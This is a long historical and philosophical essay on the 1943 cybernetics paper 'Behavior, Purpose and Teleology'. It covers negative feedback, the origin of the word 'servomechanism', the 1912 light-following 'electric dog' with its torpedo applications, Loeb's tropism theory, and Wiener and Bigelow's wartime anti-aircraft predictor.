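# Purpose in goal-seeking machines: the cybernetic argument from servomechanisms

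## What the 1943 paper claimed about machines and purpose

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is a seven-page essay and one of the founding texts of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It claims that some machines "are intrinsically purposeful" and gives as its example a "torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism". The essay never defines "intrinsically", but it contrasts the torpedo with a gun, which people merely use for a purpose, so the word seems to mean that the torpedo's purpose belongs to its own working and not only to the people who build or fire it. Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, Norbert Wiener a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Julian Bigelow an engineer. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build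 an anti-aircraft predictor, as Andrew Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

### Why purpose was a suspect word

Teleology is explanation by ends. Aristotle's example was a man who walks in order to be healthy. He said that health is the cause of the walking, but the health comes after the walk, so a "final cause" of this kind, read literally, comes later than its effect. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel's version of this complaint, that teleology amounts to a belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization". Nagel called this a species of superstition.

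Psychologists had a further reason to avoid the word "purpose". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, methodological behaviourism holds that psychology should study the behaviour of organisms and not their mental states, and purposes looked like mental states. Decades later, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote that "final causes were soon ruled out of physics and eventually out of biology", and asked why human behaviour should be the exception (*Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation).

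Not everyone had agreed with this. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, had held that the same psychological event, such as greeting a friend, can take endlessly many physical forms, so only a description by goals can identify it; *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* sets out his view. Edward Tolman treated the behaviour of the whole animal as goal-directed when most of his colleagues were looking for chains of reflexes. Von Glasersfeld also reports Gerd Sommerhoff's observation that once a rat has learned where the food is in a maze, it will swim there if the maze is flooded, even though its muscles must now move quite differently. An experimenter who counts arrivals at the food box or presses of a lever is already recording behaviour by its goals.

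Rosenblueth and colleagues adopted behaviourism's method and restored purpose to it. On their definition, to study an object behaviouristically is to examine its output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and the relation of that output to its input (any outside event that changes the object). This method leaves out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. "Behaviour" covers any change in an object that an observer can detect from outside. This definition applies to amoebas and amplifiers alike, so it is too broad to be useful until behaviour is sorted into kinds.

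### Negative feedback

The device that let them keep purpose without the backward cause is negative feedback: control in which the measured error serves to reduce that error. The error is the difference between the present state and the goal state. Take a ship that should head due east, 90 degrees on the compass, and at the moment heads 74. The error is 16 degrees. Suppose the steering gear turns the ship through half of whatever error the compass shows and then reads the compass again. The heading goes to 82, 86, 88 and 89, and the error falls to 8, 4, 2 and 1. If *e* is the error and *k* the fraction of it that the gear corrects at each step, the rule is

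next *e* = (1 − *k*) × *e*

and with *k* at one half the error halves every time.

If a squall knocks the ship back ten degrees just as it reaches 88, the heading becomes 78 and the error 12. The next three steps bring the ship to 84, 87 and 88.5. The gear makes these corrections without any information about squalls. A second ship follows a preset list of turns (8 degrees, then 4, 2 and 1), whatever happens on the way. After the same squall, it makes its last one-degree turn and ends on 79, eleven degrees off.

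No future event causes anything in the example. Each turn depends on a compass reading that the gear already has and on its current setting of 90 degrees. Wiener described feedback as controlling a system by "reinserting into it the results of its past performance", a line that the historian Otto Mayr quotes. In the torpedo's case, "goal" can mean either the target ship or the hit. The ship is already in the water, and sound or light from it reaches the torpedo, but the hit is in the future and has no effect on the torpedo's steering.

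Later writers, including the author of *The Engineering of Purpose*, credit Rosenblueth and colleagues with the view that present causes with present effects, arranged in a circle, could explain purposeful behaviour. This is a fair use of their idea but goes further than their text. They put causality outside the scope of the essay and declared purposefulness "quite independent of causality, initial or final". They thought teleology had been discredited because people had defined it to include a cause later than its effect, and scientists who rejected such causes had rejected purpose too. They used "teleology" to mean only purpose controlled by negative feedback, and its opposite was behaviour without such control. Teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism, so a target-seeking torpedo can be as deterministic as a falling rock.

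They also warned that engineers use "feed-back" more loosely, for any arrangement that returns part of a machine's output to its input. Their example was the electrical amplifier, in which, they said, the returned signal adds to the original one (positive feedback) and corrects nothing. This description of amplifiers was out of date. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Laboratories had worked out how to steady a telephone amplifier with negative feedback, by building in far more amplification than he needed and sacrificing most of it. The distinction is still sound. If the ship's steering gear were reversed, so that it added half the error instead of removing it, an error of 16 degrees would grow to 24, then 36.

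Negative feedback can also fail. If the gear corrects by two and a half times the error at each step, the ship swings from 16 degrees on one side to 24 on the other, then back to 36 on the first. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots by more, and eventually misses it. They thought this was strikingly similar to how the hand of a patient with cerebellar disease swings more and more widely as it brings a glass to the mouth. Engineers prevent such swings by damping, which slows the correction as the error shrinks.

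### The branches of the classification

The classification of behaviour starts with the source of its energy. In *active* behaviour, the object is the source of the energy in its output, even if it took that energy in earlier and stored it. In *passive* behaviour, the energy comes directly from outside. The flight of a thrown stone is passive, and so is the soaring of a bird, because the bird steers on air currents whose energy remains external to it.

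"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, or random. An act is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. The paper rejects the view that all machines are purposeful and gives three counterexamples. A roulette wheel is designed precisely for purposelessness. A clock is designed with a purpose, and its movement is orderly, but there is no "specific final condition toward which the movement of the clock strives". A gun may be used for a definite purpose, but it works the same way when someone shoots at random. The paper's example of an intrinsically purposeful machine is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism.

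A clock serves its maker's purpose by showing the time, but its behavior is not itself purposeful, because its hands have no final position to reach. They get to twelve and go on past it. A second reason, which the 1943 paper does not give at this point but which follows from what it says about error, is that a clock cannot compare itself with the right time, so one that runs ten minutes slow stays slow. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering, draws the same contrast with a rowing boat. A clockwork boat would replace the coxswain, who watches the course, with a phonograph that shouts orders to the crew on a preset schedule.

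Von Glasersfeld objected to these examples because a roulette table does have a function, which is to produce random numbers, and a casino would consider it a costly failure if it did not. He preferred the cybernetician Gordon Pask's distinction between the purpose *for* a machine, which its designer has, and the purpose *in* it. His objection exposes a careless phrase but does less damage to the paper's underlying distinction. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" explicitly grants that the clock has a purpose in its designer's mind and denies only that its performance is purposeful. The phrase "final condition" is a weaker spot. The governor on a steam engine, a textbook case of negative feedback, holds a speed for as long as the engine runs and, like the clock, never reaches a final condition. The paper's later formula, behaviour under the control of the error, includes the governor, while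 the earlier one arguably excludes it along with the clock.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" further divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal modify it while it is going on. Behaviour modified in this way is called feedback, or teleological, behaviour, and the rest is non-feedback behaviour. Examples of non-feedback behaviour are a snake striking at a frog, a frog striking at a fly, and a machine set to run into a lamp although it cannot sense light. The paper describes the strikes as so fast that nerve impulses would hardly have time to travel from the eye to the brain and out to the muscles before the movement was over. Continuous feedback works better, especially when the goal moves.

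Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to and shows no sign of extrapolating that source's path. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. This is first-order prediction, since the cat need foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow takes prediction of a still higher order.

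"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argued that prediction is limited by both the senses and internal organisation. Prediction requires at least two coordinates, time and one direction in space. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, according to the paper, because the strength of a scent tells it only distance. A machine that is to head off a moving light needs a photoelectric cell and also the structure to interpret the cell's output. Rats and dogs, the paper suggested, probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and this might be part of the gap between humans and other mammals.

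Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that each division in their classification of behaviour picks out one feature arbitrarily and lumps together everything that lacks it, and that one could just as well sort behaviour into continuous and discontinuous. They valued the scheme because it applies to both organisms and machines. The broad classes were common to both, though a narrow class might belong to only one (no machine of 1943 could write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary, and no animal rolls on wheels). The deep differences they saw were in structure, which the behaviouristic method leaves out. Their examples were proteins against metal, and the roughly 120 million light receptors of an eye against the single scanning beam of a television set.

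### What the argument asserts

The 1943 paper makes three claims, and each could be true without the others. One is that some machines have intrinsic purpose. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, credits cybernetics with helping to separate goal-directed organisation from conscious intention and from an external designer, which is the most sympathetic version of the 1943 claim. But the 2026 paper also distinguishes systems whose own organisation generates their norms from systems whose apparent goals come from a designer or an observer, and a torpedo seems to be the second kind.

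Another claim is that the goal is fixed while the route, the sequence of movements by which the device reaches it, is not set in advance. A torpedo's builders supply a steering rule, a fixed relation between what the torpedo senses and how it moves, and its route depends on both this rule and what the target does. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not use these terms, but their light-chasing machine works this way, since the direction and intensity of the light control its path. The claim is modest, and the ship example already supports it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once it has a target, but not where the target comes from.

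"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also traces the idea of purpose to our awareness of voluntary activity. In its example, a person who lifts a glass of water selects "a specific purpose, not a specific movement". If having a purpose means holding an end and letting the movements follow, then a machine that does the same, such as the torpedo, can fairly be called purposeful.

### Two tensions in the text

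"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which makes purpose depend at least partly on the interpreter. Yet it also calls the torpedo *intrinsically* purposeful, and says that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". The paper acknowledges part of this problem. It admits that its definition is vague, "and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept as useful. It does not mention a further difficulty. Its method, by definition, omits the "intrinsic organization" of the object, so calling a purpose intrinsic makes a claim about exactly what the method excludes.

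A simple test can partly repair this. Two machines run towards a lamp, one guided by its light and the other merely aimed at it. As long as the lamp stays put, an outside observer may see no difference between them. If the lamp moves, the first machine turns to follow it while the second carries straight on. This test uses only inputs and outputs, and it gives "intrinsic" the definite meaning that the behaviour follows the goal when the goal moves. It does not settle whether following a goal counts as purpose, an objection the philosopher Richard Taylor pressed against the paper in 1950.

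The other tension concerns feedback. "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", they wrote, but a few lines later they described purposeful behaviour without it. The sentence in between could reconcile the two claims, since it says that an object needs signals from the goal only "at some time" to attain it. The frog sees the fly before it strikes, even if it sees nothing during the strike. But this reading stretches "negative feedback", which they had just defined as control by a running error, to include aiming with a single look before the movement starts.

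Even the broader definition does not cover the paper's own example of a machine that runs into a lamp without being able to sense light. The machine never receives a signal from the lamp; only the person who aimed it does. If that is enough to make the machine's behaviour purposeful, it is hard to see why a gun aimed at the lamp would not qualify too. Yet "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" lists the gun among things without intrinsic purpose. The simplest solution is to stop classing the aimed machine as purposeful and attribute the purpose to the person who aimed it. Intrinsic purpose in machines then coincides with negative feedback, which is also the position the paper reaches when it discusses teleology.

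### Where the word "servomechanism" came from

Right after the torpedo example, Rosenblueth and colleagues added that engineers already had the right word for such machines, "servomechanisms", a term "coined precisely to designate machines with intrinsic purposeful behavior". This account of the term's origin is wrong.

The word *servomotor*, which is older than *servomechanism*, comes from French. Joseph Farcot, an engineer whose firm built steam steering gear for ships, wrote in an 1873 book that a new engine needed a new name, and that he had called his *servo-moteur ou moteur asservi*. Merriam-Webster translates the second phrase as "subjugated motor" and traces the first to the Latin *servus*, a slave. Owen (1996), in *Origins of the Servo-Motor*, dates Farcot's use of the name to 1868. Farcot's stated aim was to put an engine under the absolute control of an operator's hand, and the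 name refers to this obedience rather than to the negative feedback the steering gear used. According to Google Arts & Culture, the helmsman moved a light control, steam pushed the rudder, and the control rods automatically shut off the steam as the rudder neared the angle he had set.

Under *Servo-motor*, Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913) lists the compressed-air motor that moves the rudders of a Whitehead torpedo "so as to correct deviations from the course". The error here is a departure from a course, and the definition doesn't mention a target. Merriam-Webster dates the word "servomechanism" to 1926, and the entry for *servomécanisme* in CNRTL, a French lexical database, cites "servo-mechanism" in a 1932 technical dictionary of the motor trade.

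*From the July 29, 1933, issue* (Science News, 1933) described a "servo-mechanism" by Harold Hazen and others at MIT that followed an ink line on paper "like a dog with his nose to a trail". Black ink covered the paper on one side of the line, and a photoelectric cell viewed the boundary through a slit. If the cell received too much light, the motor moved the slit towards the black; if it received too little, the motor moved the slit towards the white. When the view was half black and half white, the motor received no current. In the 1943 scheme, this is feedback without prediction, the same class as the bloodhound.

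The following year, Hazen defined a servomechanism as a power-amplifying device whose driving element responds to "the difference between the input to the servo and its output". This became the standard engineering definition. He remarked that in a small boat, where the wheel moves the rudder directly, the helmsman serves as a "human servo-mechanism". Bennett (1984), in *Harold Hazen and the Theory and Design of Servomechanisms*, ranks the paper with James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper for its influence on control engineering. Hazen's definition includes error and amplification but not purpose, and the input can come from any person or thing.

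Wiener almost certainly knew of this usage. According to Mindell, he advised the MIT laboratory where Hazen worked and proposed the optical method of calculation behind the Cinema Integraph, the machine for which Hazen designed his fast servomechanism. The sentence about coinage is therefore better read as a proposal about how to see these devices than as a report of how engineers named them. The class of machines is roughly right, since Hazen's servos do act on error, but control engineers had been moving away from this kind of vocabulary. In 1922 Nicolas Minorsky, writing on automatic steering, argued that what people called the helmsman's intuition was only suitable timing based on observation. Mindell counts this as a first step away from describing such machines in human terms.

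## The electric dog, 1912–1916

In 1912, ten years before Minorsky's paper on steering, two American inventors built a box on three wheels that followed a lamp around a room. Benjamin Miessner had learned radio in the US Navy. His employer, John Hays Hammond Jr., was developing boats and torpedoes that an operator could steer by radio from the shore. They called the box an "orientation mechanism", but it soon became better known as the electric dog. Its path depended on the light from a moving goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues still presented such a machine as a supposition in 1943.

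### How the box followed a lamp

Miessner (1916), in *Radiodynamics*, a book on the wireless control of torpedoes, described the box as about three feet long, one and a half feet wide and one foot high. An electric motor drove the two front wheels, and electromagnets swivelled a single rear wheel to steer. The front had two lenses, each five inches across. Each lens had a cell behind it made of selenium, an element that conducts electricity better when light falls on it. A screen stuck out between the lenses, so a lamp off to one side lit only the cell on that side.

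A selenium cell passes too little current to turn a motor or pull a wheel. Each cell therefore worked a relay, a switch that a weak current operates and that controls a stronger one. The two relays controlled larger switches for the motor and the steering magnets, which gave the box four states:

| Light falls on | Drive motor | Rear wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither cell | off | no steering | none |
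| the left cell only | on | swivelled | turns left |
| the right cell only | on | swivelled the other way | turns right |
| both cells | on | straight | runs straight ahead |

When the lamp is to the right, the right-hand cell passes current, the motor starts, and a magnet swivels the rear wheel so that the box turns right. The turn brings the left-hand cell out of the screen's shadow. Once light reaches both cells, the rear wheel straightens and the box drives straight toward the lamp. If the lamp moves, one cell falls into shadow and the box turns again.

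This is negative feedback. The error is the angle between the box's heading and the lamp, and each turn reduces it. The correction is cruder than in the earlier example of the ship's steering gear, because the circuit detects only which side the lamp is on. The box therefore turns as sharply for a small error as for a large one. Miessner wrote that it ran straight when both cells had equal light. If the relays simply opened and closed, as his description suggests, it would also have run straight under unequal light, as long as each cell had enough to work its relay.

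The box moved at about three feet per second, and its smallest turning circle was about ten feet across. A full circle therefore took about ten seconds, and a right-angled turn covered about eight feet. When Miessner shaded the lamp or switched it off, the box stopped at once, and it set off again when the light returned. It also stopped if the lamp got too far away, because the cells then conducted hardly better than in the dark.

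A switch reversed the motor's connections, and the box then backed away from the lamp "in a most surprising manner". Miessner mentioned no change to the steering. If the steering magnets kept their old connections, each turn in reverse would have swung the front of the box further from the lamp, much as the ship's reversed gear adds to its error. In that case, the box could have backed away steadily only while light reached both cells.

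The first idea for the dog came from Hammond, in a two-page letter of March 2, 1912, with a rough sketch, according to Miessner's memoir *On the Early History of Radio Guidance* (1964). In the sketch, each selenium cell's relay fed a magnet, and the two magnets pulled the steering arm in opposite directions, presumably so that equal light would hold the wheel straight. Miessner thought this unworkable, because relays sensitive enough for the cells could not carry the current for the magnets, and the magnets would always pull against each other. While Hammond was at a radio conference in London, Miessner and a mechanic, Joseph Broich, built something quite different. Miessner published the memoir after Hammond had co-written a history of the work that left him out, so he had reason to play down Hammond's part. He still conceded that the idea was Hammond's, and that Hammond had taken it from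 the biologist Jacques Loeb.

### Loeb's moth

Loeb worked at the Rockefeller Institute in New York and was known for his theory of tropisms, movements that light, gravity or some other outside influence forces on an organism. *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* (Loeb, 1918) explains how light does this. Most animals have matching left and right halves. Light sets off chemical reactions in the eyes, which act through the nerves to change how hard the muscles pull. If the left eye receives more light, the muscles that turn the animal left pull harder, and it veers left. When it faces the light, both eyes receive the same amount, the muscles on both sides pull equally, and the animal goes straight ahead. In Loeb's view the animal is "forced to go where carried by its legs", though an onlooker may think that it wants to reach the light.

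His best evidence came from the physiologist Walter Garrey, who painted over the right eye of robber flies. The flies circled to the left, towards the open eye. After two or three days Garrey cracked off the paint. The right eye had become more sensitive in the dark, and the flies now circled to the right, some for two hours or longer, although both eyes received the same light. Garrey pointed out that the flies had nothing left to avoid, and that any habit they had formed would have sent them the other way. This is good evidence that a difference between the two sides steers these flies.

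Miessner used the theory to explain his box, comparing its two cells with two light-sensitive organs on a moth. But he added that a moth lit from only one side feels something like pain and keeps its body in the position that spares it, which brought a motive back into the explanation. Loeb rejected this kind of reasoning, writing that nobody could measure the sensations of lower animals and so there was "at present no place for them in science". His 1918 book reprints a magazine version of Miessner's description, with an ellipsis where *Radiodynamics* has the passage about pain.

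Loeb gave the electric dog a short chapter. He argued that the best proof that apparently voluntary acts are physical would be a machine with the same sort of volition as an animal going to the light, and that Hammond had supplied one. He saw no more reason to credit lower animals with curiosity or pleasure in light than to credit the machine with them. This is a fair argument against inferring feelings from light-following alone. Loeb also claimed that the machine supported his theory because it had been built on that theory, which went too far. The machine shows that comparing two light sensors is enough to produce light-following, but not that any animal does it that way.

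The moth turned out to be a poor example. In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) tracked insects in three dimensions around lamps and found that they turn their backs to the light rather than steering directly towards it. This sends them flying at right angles to the light's direction.

### Two opposite lessons

Loeb concluded that the study of animal conduct becomes scientific only when it "drops the question of purpose". He compared this step to Galileo's break with Aristotle. Twenty-five years later, Rosenblueth and colleagues classified tropisms as purposeful behaviour with feedback but without prediction. Neither side thought that a future event pulls the organism along, or needed to assume that the organism had a conscious wish.

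Loeb and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) disagreed partly because they used "purpose" in different senses. Loeb wanted to remove the kind of purpose in which an animal moves to find food or a mate, or otherwise to preserve itself or its species. A moth that flies into a candle has no purpose of this kind, but it could have one in the 1943 sense, because the goal need not do the animal any good.

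One clear advantage of the 1943 vocabulary is that it has a name for what separates the dog from a machine merely aimed at the lamp. Loeb explained why the dog turns when the lamp moves, but his term "forced movement" applies equally to both machines.

A case with two lamps supports Loeb. If one lamp shines on the left cell and another on the right, both relays close and the dog runs between the lamps. Loeb expected the same of light-seeking animals, and contrasted them with a person, who would walk to one lamp or the other. Someone who knows only the wiring can predict the dog's path, but someone who assumes its purpose is to reach a lamp will predict the wrong one. A defender of purpose can answer that the goal is light on both cells. But that is a state of the machine's own sensors, and the 1943 definition requires a definite relation to some other object. The same difficulty applies to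 later light-following machines, such as Grey Walter's "tortoises" and a small cart that Wiener used in demonstrations.

### The torpedo and the searchlight

Hammond's main project was a radio-controlled torpedo, but an enemy might jam its signals or blind its operator. Miessner described a countermeasure called "attraction by interference". The torpedo would carry the dog's apparatus, so it would steer toward an enemy ship that turned a searchlight on it. With two directional aerials in place of the selenium cells, it would steer toward the source of a jamming signal. With two underwater microphones, it could steer toward the pounding of a ship's engines. Miessner reported that a Swedish naval captain, K. O. Leon, had already applied the principle to torpedoes that followed the sound from a ship's hull, though acoustic torpedoes did not enter service until the Second World War.

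The torpedo also had to not respond to its own operator's searchlight on shore. Miessner's solution was to mount the cells on a turntable that a gyroscope kept facing out to sea. Any sufficiently bright light from seaward, including a neutral ship's, would therefore count as an enemy. Miessner did not discuss a problem that the turntable creates. The dog's cells turn with it, which reduces the error as it turns toward the light. Cells that always faced out to sea would keep showing the same side lit however far the torpedo turned, so the torpedo would need another device to compare its heading with theirs.

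Hammond's system went through official trials, but the ones that *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes in detail tested remote control rather than target-seeking. On October 6, 1914, the USS *Dolphin* tried to interfere with a radio-controlled boat on four frequencies and succeeded only within 250 feet. At that range, Howeth notes, the operators could have locked the boat on a gyroscopic course or switched it to target-seeking. In 1916 Congress set aside $750,000 for the rights to Hammond's inventions, most of it conditional on a successful demonstration. At the demonstration in 1918, operators steered an unmanned boat from the shore and from an aeroplane. The army gave up the project in 1921, and the navy acquired the rights in 1932.

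Howeth's account lets us distinguish three arrangements. Under radio control, a person watches the boat and the target, sees the error and sends the correction. On a locked course, the gyroscope and steering gear correct departures from a heading that a person has chosen, and the target does not affect the steering. In target-seeking, the boat's own apparatus detects where the target lies and steers by it. All three are servomechanisms in the sense that powered gear moves a rudder on command, but only target-seeking has the feature that led the 1943 paper to call a torpedo intrinsically purposeful.

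### Masters and wills

The press seldom distinguished between these arrangements. In *Selenium is Magic Eye Which Sees Hundreds of Miles*, a newspaper report on a demonstration by Miessner, Kenneth Payne (1915) wrote that the dog "ambled obediently out toward his master". Miessner, however, explained in the same report that when the dog sees a light, "he simply has to go". It would have followed a stranger's lamp just as readily, so its "master" was whoever held the light.

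In *A Torpedo with Eyes*, published in the March issue of *Popular Science Monthly*, Bannard (1916) imagined a torpedo that obeys "the orders of a single master" through beams of light from the shore. It would be "the projection mechanically, of this man's will" to destroy a ship. The purpose here belongs entirely to the man, and the torpedo is his instrument, like the gun in the 1943 paper. Yet Bannard ended with the man shouting "Sic!" and the torpedo darting at the enemy "almost with human intelligence", as if it could now find its own way.

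He also named the electric dog as the model for this weapon, but the dog runs towards a light, so a searchlight on shore would bring the torpedo back to the man who launched it. Miessner told Payne that a changed mechanism would avoid this by letting a searchlight behind the torpedo drive it away. In March 1912 he had also sketched another way round the problem, a turntable with two selenium cells that would keep the torpedo's light receiver facing the operator's searchlight. He never built it. The cells would have steered the receiver automatically, but only so that the torpedo could keep receiving the operator's commands.

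Nikola Tesla had drawn the distinction more clearly in 1900. Press notices in Tesla Universe's *Newspaper and magazine articles related to Nikola Tesla* quote him as saying that his radio-controlled boat had a "borrowed mind" and that he meant to build an automaton with its "own mind". According to Tesla Universe, he meant a machine that would perform many different acts in response to influences on its "sensitive organs", independently of any operator. In a 1915 letter to Miessner, printed in the memoir, he predicted a machine that would act as though it had reason, "without any wilful control from the outside". The dog works without an operator, but it has only one kind of response, and Tesla also expected his automaton to distinguish what it ought to do from what it ought not.

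At the end of *Radiodynamics*, Miessner wrote that the electric dog might soon become a real "dog of war", free of "the human element so often susceptible to trickery". It would have "but one purpose", which was to chase down and kill anything its senses could detect, "at the will of its master". The claim about trickery is odd, because an enemy could have decoyed such a weapon with a lamp on a raft. The weapon could have a purpose and still act at its master's will if the master decided whether to launch it and the purpose governed what it did afterwards. The master would choose the time and the stretch of sea, and the builder would choose the steering rule. Neither would choose the ship, which in the searchlight version would become the target when its crew switched on the light.

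## The anti-aircraft predictor, 1940–1943

The electric dog could run straight at its lamp because it kept steering until it arrived. Gunners in 1940 could not steer an anti-aircraft shell after firing it, and the shell took up to about 20 seconds to reach a high-flying aircraft. At 240 miles an hour, an aircraft covers a mile and a third in 20 seconds, so the gunners had to aim at where it would be when the shell arrived. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow spent two years on a machine to predict this point statistically. No gun crew ever used it, but Wiener and Bigelow were working on it when they and Rosenblueth arrived at their claim about purpose.

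### Aiming ahead

The simplest predictors assume that the aircraft will keep flying straight. In the "memory-point" method, the machine takes the aircraft's position ten seconds ago and its position now, draws a line through them, and extends the line by twenty seconds. If *X*ₙ is one coordinate of the position at second *n* (say, the distance north of the gun), then

predicted *X*ₙ₊₂₀ = *X*ₙ + 2 × (*X*ₙ − *X*ₙ₋₁₀) = 3*X*ₙ − 2*X*ₙ₋₁₀

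The multipliers are a weakness because they magnify tracking errors. A 15-yard error in the aircraft's current position shifts the prediction by 45 yards. In his final report on the project, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) counted a shell burst as a hit only if it was within 40 yards of the aircraft. The aircraft also does not fly quite straight, because the air is bumpy and the pilot imperfect.

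The National Defense Research Committee, which organised civilian research for the American military, gave Wiener a contract on December 1, 1940. Its fire-control section, under the mathematician Warren Weaver, supervised the work. Bigelow joined that winter. According to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), he had been an electronics engineer at IBM and also flew aircraft.

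Wiener first tried a circuit whose output would run ahead of its input by a fixed time. He simulated it on MIT's differential analyser, a mechanical computer for solving equations. When he tuned it to predict straight stretches of a path well, it overshot enormously at corners. Mindell reports that Wiener came to see this conflict between accuracy and stability as "in the order of things" and compared it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how exactly both the position and the momentum of a particle can be known. Wiener therefore needed a rule for how much accuracy to give up for stability.

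### The smallest mean square error

He found the rule by treating the flight path as a time series, a list of numbers taken at regular intervals. In the version he tested in 1942, the predictor multiplies each of the last eleven positions by a weight and adds up the results:

*P*ₙ₊₂₀ = *w*₀*X*ₙ + *w*₁*X*ₙ₋₁ + … + *w*₁₀*X*ₙ₋₁₀

Here *n* is the present second, *X*ₙ is the position now, *X*ₙ₋₁ is the position one second ago, and so on back to ten seconds ago. *P*ₙ₊₂₀ is the predicted position twenty seconds from now, and *w*₀ to *w*₁₀ are the weights. The memory-point method is a special case in which *w*₀ is 3, *w*₁₀ is −2 and the other weights are zero. Wiener instead looked for the weights that minimise

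*E* = average of (*X*ₙ₊₂₀ − *P*ₙ₊₂₀)²

where *X*ₙ₊₂₀ is the aircraft's actual position twenty seconds later and the average runs over the whole flight. *E* is the mean square error.

A smaller case shows how the statistics of past flight determine the weights. Let *d*ₙ be the distance by which the aircraft has strayed to one side of a straight course at second *n*, and let the prediction for the next second be *w* × *d*ₙ. Then

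average of (*d*ₙ₊₁ − *wd*ₙ)² = *R*₀ − 2*wR*₁ + *w*²*R*₀

*R*₀ is the average of *d*ₙ², and *R*₁ is the average of *d*ₙ times *d*ₙ₊₁. Wiener called such an average product, for any chosen gap in time, an autocorrelation coefficient. The error is smallest when *w* = *R*₁/*R*₀. If *R*₀ is 100 square yards and *R*₁ is 80, the best weight is 0.8 and the mean square error is 36, compared with 100 for predicting that the aircraft will be on the straight line. If the average product for a gap of twenty seconds is only 10, the best weight is 0.1 and the error is 99. Even the best weight barely reduces the error in this case, because straying now has so little connection with straying twenty seconds later.

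With eleven weights, the same reasoning leads to a set of simultaneous equations, which Wiener solved using the autocorrelations of a recorded flight. Wiener later acknowledged in *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory* that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had published on the same problem about a year before Wiener began. Engineers still learn the method under Wiener's name, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wiener Filtering*. The method depends on the statistics staying much the same from one stretch of flight to another. Zadeh and Ragazzini (1950) pointed out in *An Extension of Wiener's Theory of Prediction* that in practice they often do not.

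Wiener also knew that *E* was the wrong thing to minimise. Gunners want hits, but hits come in whole numbers, which the mathematics of finding a minimum handles badly, so he gave the predictor a substitute goal that he could calculate with. Suppose one predictor is off by 10, 10, 10 and 100 yards, and another is off by 50 yards every time. The first scores three hits and has a mean square error of 2,575. The second scores none, yet its mean square error is lower, at 2,500. As Wiener put it, beyond a narrow zone "one miss is as useless as another". The fire-control division added a note that this was somewhat too strong, since shells sometimes did vital damage from over 400 feet away.

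### A spot of light on the wall

To test the theory, Bigelow built an apparatus that produced artificial flight paths indoors. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to keep a second spot on top of it. Bigelow deliberately made this difficult. The control set the second spot's speed rather than its position, so the operator could not stop the spot by holding the control still. Another mechanism gave the operator's hand a false feel of its own movements. Wiener described the task as "strictly beyond his capacity for accurate performance".

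The operator's spot therefore wandered around the target spot in curves that Wiener thought were "not unlike the track" of an aircraft. One pen recorded the gap between the spots as a signal. A second pen recorded that signal after it had passed through a predicting circuit, which Wiener and Bigelow had adjusted using the autocorrelation of earlier runs. According to Malapi-Nelson, the operators behaved very consistently, which fitted Wiener's belief that people under stress behave repetitively.

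George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who supervised the project for Weaver, tried the apparatus at a demonstration in July 1942. He later recalled "the feeling of having my mind read". In his diary, which Malapi-Nelson quotes, he called its behaviour "positively uncanny" when it predicted one second ahead, and wrote that Weaver threatened to saw through the table legs to look for hidden wires. Weaver still wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

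Predicting one second ahead falls far short of predicting twenty. Part of the success probably came from the control itself, because a moving spot will mostly be where its current speed takes it a second later. A machine can predict that much without information about the operator's intentions.

Historians disagree about whom the operator represented. Malapi-Nelson argues that he stood for a gunner aiming at an enemy aircraft. The historian Peter Galison, as Malapi-Nelson reads him, takes the clockwork spot for the enemy pilot and the operator for a friendly one. Wiener's report suggests that the operator represented the target's pilot, since it presents his curves as stand-ins for the track a predictor would have to extend. But the operator also had to keep one spot on another, as a gunner does when he tracks an aircraft, and this may be why the apparatus suggested that pilots and gunners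 work alike. In any of these roles, the operator used negative feedback, as the ship's steering gear does: he saw a gap, moved to close it, overshot and corrected again.

### Counting hits

In the late summer of 1942, Wiener and Bigelow toured military and research sites to learn how aircraft really fly and how well gun crews track them. They travelled without an itinerary or authorisations, and Weaver, who received the telegrams asking where they were, filed the matter under "innocents abroad". At Camp Davis in North Carolina, the Antiaircraft Artillery Board gave them records of two flights, courses 303 and 304. Both were roughly level, although 303 curved noticeably.

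The records reflected both the pilot's flying and the crew's tracking. Wiener found a dip in the data at a period of about 13.5 seconds. He took the slower swings to be the aircraft's movement and the faster ones to be tracking errors.

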